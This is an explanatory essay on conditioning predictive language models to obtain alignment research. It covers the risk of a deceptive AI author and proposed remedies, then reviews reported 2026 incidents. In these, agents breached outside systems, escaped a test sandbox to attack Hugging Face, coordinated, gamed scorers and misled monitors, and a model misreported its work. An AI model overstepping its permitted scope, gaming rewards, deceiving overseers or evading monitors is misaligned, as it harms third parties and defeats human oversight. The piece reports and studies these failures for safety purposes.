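The paper borrows a thought experiment from the original report on Eliciting Latent Knowledge. A camera watches a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what the camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the camera shows the same image as if the diamond were still there. A correct prediction of the image therefore does not reveal whether the diamond is safe.

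A language model's "camera" is everything that turns events in the world into training text, including what people choose to write, what reaches the internet, and what the developer collects and filters. The model can learn a lot about the world behind the text, but a developer can only condition it on something the camera could record. Hubinger and colleagues call such a condition an observation conditional. For example, a developer who wants a review of delicious soup can only ask for a review that calls the soup delicious, whether or not it is.

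If w is a state of the world and o is the observation in the condition, an ideal predictor weights the possible states by

P(w | o) ∝ P(w) · P(o | w)

Suppose that one research project in 1,000 finds a correct solution and reports it, 20 in 1,000 report a wrong solution with equal confidence, and the rest report no solution. Among projects that claim a solution, only one in 21, or 4.8%, has a correct one. The developer can also condition on expert reviewers having approved the report. If reviewers approve 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, 31% of the approved solutions are correct. Conditioning on more observations can raise this share further, but only if those observations are less likely when the solution is wrong than when it is correct. Adding more reviews would not filter out an error that misleads every reviewer.

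It can also be hard to foresee what a model will infer from an observation. Hubinger uses the example of a model that is given the observation that he has left the San Francisco Bay Area. If the model has little information about him, it might infer that he went home to his family. If its information includes that he grew up there, it might infer an earthquake instead. The same condition can therefore lead to very different predictions about the rest of the world.

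### Fiction, prompts and the model's own output

An impressive document may be fiction. Hubinger and colleagues point out that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be the title of a serious book or an April Fools' joke. Text from the future has the same problem, because a model trained only on past documents may treat a future date as a sign of fiction. In informal tests, a version of GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles dated after 2022 inauthentic, even if it accepted the same articles with earlier dates. The model was inconsistent and might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it with the date 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July.

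The authors expect that developers can solve this problem by adding observations. A prompt could show the textbook online on several days, along with technical reviews, news reports and digitally signed statements from researchers who had checked it.

But a very elaborate set of observations may look like a prompt. If the training data include prompts that people wrote for language models, the likeliest explanation of an improbable document may be that someone wrote it to get a prediction. The model might then continue with more instructions instead of the research. Making a prompt indistinguishable from real text is difficult, partly because some things are much easier to check than to fake. The authors therefore put more hope in a model that recognises a prompt but still predicts what would follow if the prompt's contents were real.

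A similar problem arises when the model's own earlier output is in the context. If the model treats itself as the author, whatever it writes next is a correct prediction, so accuracy no longer constrains the answer. Hubinger and colleagues think these first difficulties are unlikely to be catastrophic. A model that only extends prompts or predicts itself is commercially useless, so developers have a strong incentive to fix the problem.

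They are more worried about predictions that change what they predict. Suppose investors trust a model's forecasts of share prices. They sell if it forecasts a fall and buy if it forecasts a rise, so either forecast comes true. A model that takes this effect into account could choose the forecast that makes the world easiest to predict, which might not be good for anyone. Pre-training neither rewards nor penalises such reasoning, because the model's predictions don't affect the text it learns from.

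One proposed remedy is to condition on a world in which people ignore the model's output. But it would be strange for people to ignore such a useful tool, and other AI systems in that world might still predict what the model would have said. The authors conclude that the predicted world probably has to contain no powerful AI.

### When the likeliest author is an AI

The main difficulty is that a condition meant to select an excellent human author can select an AI instead. In one test, Hubinger and colleagues had a GPT-3.5 model write an article about the future of AI, and the article ended with a statement that an AI had written it. This is weak evidence, since the model had also been trained to follow instructions, which may have taught it to describe itself as an AI. When they asked for the author's name at the start of the article, the model gave the name Sophia.

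In the paper's chess example, an exceptionally strong game in 1990 almost certainly came from exceptional human players. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. Conditioning on an exceptionally strong game therefore implies a different source depending on the year. The same will happen in any other field where AI systems overtake people, which could include alignment research.

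An AI author is not necessarily dangerous. The danger is a deceptive AI that writes research to mislead whoever relies on it. Suppose a developer asks for a complete solution to alignment within a year. The model gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ to people producing a text that fits, and 10⁻⁴ to a deceptive AI producing one. The probability that the text comes from the AI is then

10⁻⁴ / (10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁶) = 99%

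Before conditioning, the model assigned the deceptive AI a probability of only 1 in 10,000. The condition made it the most likely source by ruling out nearly everything else.

Demanding a better result makes this worse. A capable deceptive AI could produce convincing evidence for almost any claim, so a stricter condition barely changes its chance of meeting the condition but lowers the chance that people will. If people had a 1 in 100 chance of meeting the condition, the deceptive AI would be the source only 1% of the time. If they had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the two sources would be equally likely.

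The story requires an AI in an imagined world to write for readers outside it, which may seem far-fetched. James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger suggest a motive in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022). An AI that had taken over its own world could spare some effort for fake research, in case people in another world were using a predictor to simulate it and would build what the research described. The later paper adds that a full solution within a year is also very unlikely to come about by ordinary means, so a good predictor has to compare two unlikely stories.

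This matters even if the model is not superintelligent and has never seen text by a superintelligent AI. The model only has to represent the possibility of such an AI and make a good guess at what it would write. Hubinger and colleagues compare the result to advice from a human researcher who is trying to write exactly what a malicious superintelligence would. Trusting that advice would be unwise, even though the researcher has only human abilities.

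### Safe only if the world was already safe

If the model is a good predictor, the probability it gives to dangerous AI will reflect how likely dangerous AI really is. Suppose the deceptive source in the example above has a probability of 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁴. The output then comes from people 99% of the time. The model and the condition are the same, but the prediction is now fairly safe because deceptive AI was already very unlikely.

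This leads Hubinger and colleagues to a serious objection to their own proposal. Predicting the future is dangerous when misaligned AI is likely to appear, which is also when developers badly need the help. It is probably safe when misaligned AI is unlikely, but then the help is less needed. Unless developers can make prediction safe in the cases where they need it, conditioning does not reduce the overall risk.

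The argument does not show that the outputs would be useless in every dangerous world. People might be on course to build a dangerous AI in ten years but have almost no chance of building one this year, in which case some short-range predictions could still be useful. The remedies mostly try to take advantage of such cases.

### How far the remedies go

Metadata, such as a document's date and web address, can make the condition more precise. If every training document carries these labels, a developer can ask for a page from a particular research site instead of a page that mentions the site. This should make parody less likely and help the model separate real future documents from present-day fiction about the future. But a label is another observation that someone could have faked, and it does not show whether a person wrote a page on a reputable site.

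A developer can also describe a world in which AI progress has slowed, to see what researchers would write if they had more time. Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing a disaster that destroys chip factories, a sharp rise in the price of computing, or a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive.

Suppose a suitable disaster has one chance in 1,000, and the researchers who survive it have one chance in ten of solving the problem. The human route then has a probability of 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher than in the original example. If the probability that a deceptive AI already exists is 10⁻⁵, and the disaster prevents anyone from building another, people are the source 91% of the time. If that probability is instead 10⁻³, the share falls to 9%, because a future disaster cannot remove an AI that is already present and able to fake the evidence. The authors warn that the probability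 that such an AI already exists could be quite high by the time anyone has a model good enough for this plan.

A model trained only on text from before powerful AI would assign a low prior probability to a deceptive AI having written anything. However, this restriction shrinks the training set and leaves fewer useful conditions. Training on recent text and then asking about an altered past avoids these limits but brings back earlier problems. If the training data shows there was no nuclear war in 2020, for example, the model might treat a report of one as fiction or as evidence of manipulation.

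Another option is to remove AI-written text from the training data. The data could still describe AI systems but would contain nothing they wrote, so the model might learn that its "camera" records only human-written text. But even a few AI-written documents missed by the filter would contradict that. A powerful AI could also persuade people to write what it wanted, and their text would pass the filter.

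Developers could instead describe a world where AI systems are more likely to be aligned, for example because all the major companies adopted a safer way of building them. Developers would need some idea of what that safer way is. If the model has strong evidence that a method fails, it will treat reports of the method's success as mistaken or deceptive. The authors therefore see this approach mainly as a backup.

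Splitting a project into many short predictions keeps each one close to the present, but the risks add up. If each of 100 predictions has an independent 1% chance of coming from a deceptive AI, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. Feeding the results of one prediction into the next is worse, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight is even less likely to have a human source than research that took a year.

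The authors also consider accepting only proofs that a computer can check, so that their source matters less. They doubt this would be enough, because people know how to formally verify almost nothing they want from a powerful AI, and the checking program may have flaws.

The most dependable remedy is to ask for less. A developer can write a list of increasingly demanding conditions, measure the quality of the output for each, and stop when it no longer improves, since further demands would make an AI source more likely without producing better work. When nobody can measure the quality, it is unclear when to stop. The method is also limited to what some group of people could plausibly achieve, because asking for something beyond any human society is in effect asking for an AI author.

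A model might assign some probability to its training data having come from a simulation run by a future AI, which could change the simulation to influence the model's predictions. The developer can't rule this out by choosing a different condition, because anything they condition on could also happen in the simulation. Hubinger and colleagues think that ruling it out would probably require tools for inspecting the model's internal workings.

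### Could a manipulator foresee the condition?

The calculations so far assume that a deceptive AI knows what the developer will ask for and can always arrange it. Jermyn questioned this in a comment on the post by Lucassen and Hubinger. If the AI had only a small chance p of guessing the condition, its weight would be multiplied by p. In the original example, an AI that guesses right once in 1,000 attempts would have a weight of 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁴, and people would be the source 91% of the time.

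Jermyn proposed making the condition harder for a manipulator to guess by preparing many equally useful conditions and choosing one at random. Lucassen replied with an example in which four useful events cannot happen together and each has a natural probability of one in eight. If the developer picks one at random, a manipulator who knows the list has a one in four chance of having arranged the right one. Conditioning on the chosen event doubles the odds of manipulation, because one in four is twice one in eight. But conditioning on any one of the four happening would also double the odds, since a manipulator could be sure of arranging one and their combined natural probability is one half.

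So in this example, choosing at random has no advantage over using a broader condition. Jermyn accepted the point and restated it as advice to use the least specific condition that achieves the goal. Lucassen wanted a more rigorous proof before abandoning the idea, because more complicated cases might differ.

The exchange does not resolve Jermyn's original doubt. A manipulator might not know the list, or might be unable to arrange every event on it. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of perfect foresight is not fully true, and that conditioning would be safer if foresight were imperfect. The 99% figure is therefore close to a worst case for those starting probabilities, but developers have no obvious way to measure how much better the real figure would be.

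### The case for taking the risk

Lucassen and Hubinger argue that the risk of a manipulated prediction has to be compared with the risks of having no prediction. Without it, people might fail to solve alignment before someone builds a dangerous AI, or might cause a disaster through a drastic attempt to prevent one. Accepting a small risk from a prediction can be worthwhile if it reduces a larger risk.

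Let n be the probability that the model gives to a world without a manipulator before any condition, and c the probability that a plan would succeed in such a world. Assuming that the real world contains no manipulator, carrying out the plan succeeds with probability c. Conditioning on its success and reading the results gives a genuine solution with probability

n · c / (n · c + 1 − n)

For a plan with a 10% chance of success, this is 91% if n is 0.99, 47% if n is 0.9 and 9% if n is 0.5. Prediction is more likely to succeed than carrying out the plan whenever n is greater than 1/(2 − c), which is slightly more than one half for unpromising plans. Prediction has this advantage because conditioning discards the worlds in which the plan fails, while people who carry out the plan may end up in one of them.

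A prediction can also be useful where a real plan would fail, because the solution only has to exist in writing. Researchers who solved alignment after a nuclear war might be unable to use their work, but someone reading the prediction could. This doesn't work for political success, because predicting that governments had signed a good treaty would not produce the treaty.

This comparison treats a failed plan and a manipulated answer as equally bad. With the earlier probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, it favours prediction, which succeeds 1% of the time, while the plan succeeds one time in a million. The other 99% of predictions would come from a deceptive AI. To guard against such choices, Lucassen and Hubinger say a developer should never use a condition whose probability is below the odds of a manipulator multiplied by the odds of success with the best alternative. If the alternative has an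 even chance of success, its odds are 1, so the condition needs a probability of at least one in 10,000. The condition in the example is 100 times less likely than that.

The rule depends on numbers that people would have to estimate, including the probability the model assigns to a manipulator existing. It also requires everyone with access to the model to follow it. Hubinger and colleagues worry that one curious member of a careful team could defeat its precautions by asking for a prediction about their great-grandchildren or about share prices in the year they plan to retire.

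### Are language models predictors of the world?

All of this assumes that a language model works out what is happening in the world and then predicts what its "camera" will record. Hubinger and colleagues list other possibilities, including that the model could be a loose collection of rules of thumb or a deceptive agent that predicts well only to gain power. They reject the idea that a strong model simulates only the author of a text, because what people write depends on the world around them.

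When Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues published the paper as a series of forum posts, one reader objected to the assumption that a model infers hidden states of the world from observations, calling it extremely strong and probably not true. One author replied that they did not expect a model to do this literally, and that it was only a way of thinking about how a predictor might work.

The reply makes the proposal more plausible but less precise. A model that accepts a prompt about snow in New York in July is not using all the evidence about the world, and might not infer a hidden AI from an improbable prompt either. That would weaken both the argument about deceptive sources and the reason for expecting good research, since the model is supposed to use the same kind of inference to work out what a talented team would discover. It is also unclear, as discussed earlier, whether models that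 developers have trained on human feedback are still predictors.

### Human authors and AI assistants

The proposal's central advice was to have models predict people, not AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues noted that most developers of chat models were already doing the opposite, and developers still train models to answer as an AI assistant. Hubinger and colleagues recognised that this has practical advantages, because a model that predicts a helpful human would claim to be human, which could mislead users. To avoid this, they suggested predicting a person pretending to be an AI, or using a second model to rewrite the answers.

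In Anthropic's persona selection model, described earlier, the character that training selects is an AI. If that account is right, the chess problem has partly changed. The language model already predicts an AI as the author of an assistant's excellent answer, so the answer's safety depends on what kind of AI the model predicts.

A corpus with only human authors has also become harder to assemble. Developers now deliberately use model-written text in pre-training and fine-tuning, as in the Olmo 3 instruction data. People who want human text may still get model-written text, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected had happened with their crowdsourced answers. Under the original proposal, every AI-written document raises the chance that the model will attribute good work to an AI.

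Tice and colleagues added examples of well-behaved AI during pre-training, which resembles the proposal's backup remedy of making aligned AI more likely in the predicted world. This greatly reduced misaligned choices in their base models. But people could grade the answers to their test questions, so the result is weak evidence about what a model would write when nobody could tell good research from a convincing imitation.

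## What recent incidents show, and what developers add

Models can also work for hours as agents, repeatedly choosing an action, such as running a command, and reading the result. A record of earlier actions stays in the context, so an agent conditions each new action partly on its own past behaviour. In 2026, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' computers during security tests, and both companies published detailed accounts.

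### Claude Mythos 5 and the simulated internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four such incidents. All happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The prompts told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards against hacking that its released models have, which is standard when testing what a model can do.

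Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic at first took this reasoning at face value and called the incidents closer to operational failures, but now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

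The researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so after only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to publish the package, the model acknowledged this about 88% of the time. That fell to about 15% by action 250 and to almost zero around action 1,400, when it published the package.

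### The likeliest next step and the permitted one

One possible reason is that the accumulating context outweighs the instructions, as it can in long conversations. After a model has taken hundreds of steps in an attack, its most likely next step is to continue the attack, even if the developer wants it to stop.

Anthropic replayed the transcript from points near the harmful actions to test whether the model was continuing mainly because it had already started. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope and varied how many turns came between the reminder and the action.

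| Turns after the reminder | Replays that stopped | Odds of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 1 | 55% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.8 to 1 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.7 to 1 |

Without a reminder, no replay stopped. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in two of the other incidents. The first turn cut the odds of stopping by a factor of about seven, and the next two by only about 1.5 and 1.2. The factor would be constant if every turn counted equally as evidence against the reminder. Perhaps one turn of carrying on regardless is enough to suggest that the reminder need not be followed.

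Other researchers have described similar effects. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that agents wrongly imitate their own earlier responses, as if these were examples in a few-shot prompt. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues warn that a model's apparent beliefs can change unnoticed as text builds up in its context.

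Momentum does not fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour. At one decision point, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still took the forbidden action about 45% of the time. A model that was only mistaken about its surroundings should have acted differently once corrected. Telling the model unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. Its tools for reading the model's internal activity found only weak evidence of unexpressed doubts.

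Anthropic found no single cause in training, but it found two possible contributors. Many training tasks use simulated websites, so the model may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it is unsure. Anthropic had also dropped some early training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was blocked. It suspected these tasks made the model lazy, and its employees found the version trained without them more usable. Anthropic now considers dropping them a mistake. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the final Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 for biased reasoning, compared with about 2.8 for a version trained with more such tasks.

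Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. Faulty containment therefore explains how the model reached outside systems in Anthropic's tests, but not why it attacked them.

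### Unstated limits and impossible tasks

The test set-up played a larger part in the other three incidents. None of the prompts listed which systems were in scope. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. It recognised the company was real but assumed the exercise included it. In replays, it accessed the company's system about 69% of the time. A notice forbidding access cut this to about 23%, and in almost all of those cases it only read data. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. The model obeyed the limit when the operator stated it firmly, but its training had not taught it to check for permission before attacking a real company.

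An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task did not work, and it then broke into a third party's system. An internal research model also lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down. When Anthropic replayed that moment with a way to end the task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns. In the original run, the model stopped attacking when it recognised a real company's name. It stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

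### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent researchers to OpenAI to investigate. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

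In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, whereas METR concludes that they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked. The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

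Training probably contributed, because it had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking rules. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a positive reward. The reward imposed the condition "the output matches", but OpenAI wanted "the agent did the work". OpenAI also found that unauthorised probing of infrastructure increased during one of the training runs behind the model that drove most of the attack.

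An experiment by Anthropic supports this explanation. In a simplified simulation of the attack, none of the eight production models tested attacked Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to exploit flaws in scoring did so in 38% of runs.

OpenAI also lists messages from other agents among the causes, since agents that found the board could read about cheating already under way. These messages in the agents' context resembled an adversarial prompt, except that the models wrote them.

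The test made the problem worse. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

Containment failed too. The agents shared a service for installing software. They could use it to leave messages for one another, and unknown flaws in it gave them a route to the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. According to Axios' summary of OpenAI's report, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

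OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, switching to the system prompt and surrounding software of its commercial products reduced the rate of attempts by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that prompts can still have a large effect, although OpenAI changed the software at the same time. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and any of them could have shared what it found.

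The evidence does not show how much each factor mattered. METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their review did not cover earlier incidents in training, so no independent party has confirmed OpenAI's account of what the models learned in training.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October launch after its own tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised.

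According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become better at avoiding "laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance staying within scope against pushing through obstacles. Anthropic faced a similar choice with Mythos 5. Training that rewards a model for finishing a task may weaken the condition that it use only permitted means.

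OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor and found it worse, so faulty containment cannot explain these results. But the news reports give no error rates or details of the tests, and OpenAI is still investigating the cause. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company plans more reinforcement learning for the underlying model.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

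Developers add other safeguards around a trained model because they expect it to fail sometimes. One such safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that reads a request or response and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Classifiers mainly address the second demand, that a condition hold on hostile or unforeseen inputs.

Anthropic ran the cyber classifiers from three of its released models on the transcripts of the three incidents it had studied in depth. All three classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. Even when given only the model's actions, they flagged more than 40% of turns, and a single flag is enough to end a session.

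Classifiers also block legitimate work. Anthropic does not use them in its own security tests because they flag too much. Even a low error rate disrupts many long tasks. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless turn in 1,000, and any flag ends the session, 63% of harmless sessions with 1,000 turns will end early.

### Monitoring what agents do

A monitor can judge each action in context instead of looking only for dangerous topics. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an automatic mode that checks proposed actions and blocks those that break its rules. Anthropic estimates that this mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that model's attack looked like an ordinary exercise. Mythos 5 often tried to get around the blocks, though only in simple ways.

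Monitoring is also meant to help with the third demand by checking work that nobody has time to read. But a model can mislead the monitor that checks it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the rate rose to about 50%.

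OpenAI is nonetheless expanding its monitoring of models' reasoning. It says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The two findings are compatible, because the OpenAI agents openly described their attempts to deceive the scorer, while Mythos 5 argued that it was doing nothing wrong. The monitoring requires staff on call at all hours and interrupts research. OpenAI expects teams to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

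OpenAI recommends several independent safeguards for each security goal. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but up to 10% if the same misleading text gets past both.

### Access limits, outside evaluators and safety cases

Limiting a model's access reduces the harm it can do on any input, including inputs its developer did not foresee. This works whether or not training imposed the intended condition, but it makes the model less useful. OpenAI had provided the shared software service because some research needed it, and removed it from that environment after the attack. Limiting access also does not address the third demand, since a flawed plan can still cause harm when a person carries it out.

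Outside evaluators can test whether the developer's description of a model is accurate, which is relevant to the first demand and, to some extent, the third. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says no undisclosed redaction affected its conclusions. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate its incidents. According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

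A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can cover all three demands, but whoever writes it has to justify every premise and may conclude that the system should not be used. If the safety case for one of these tests had relied on the agents having no internet access, it would have been wrong. Pre-release testing would not have supplied a reliable premise either, because Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

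### Whether training could be enough

Neither company claims in its account of the incidents that training alone is sufficient. Anthropic comes closest, saying that current methods can probably fix the specific failures it found. Results from its newer models partly support this. In simulated tasks that could not be completed inside a sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. In simulated capture-the-flag exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

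The newer models took those harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, so the tests may exaggerate how often the models would cause real harm. But Mythos 5 also stated that an environment was a simulation when it was not. Anthropic still describes robustly aligning much more powerful models as an unsolved technical problem.
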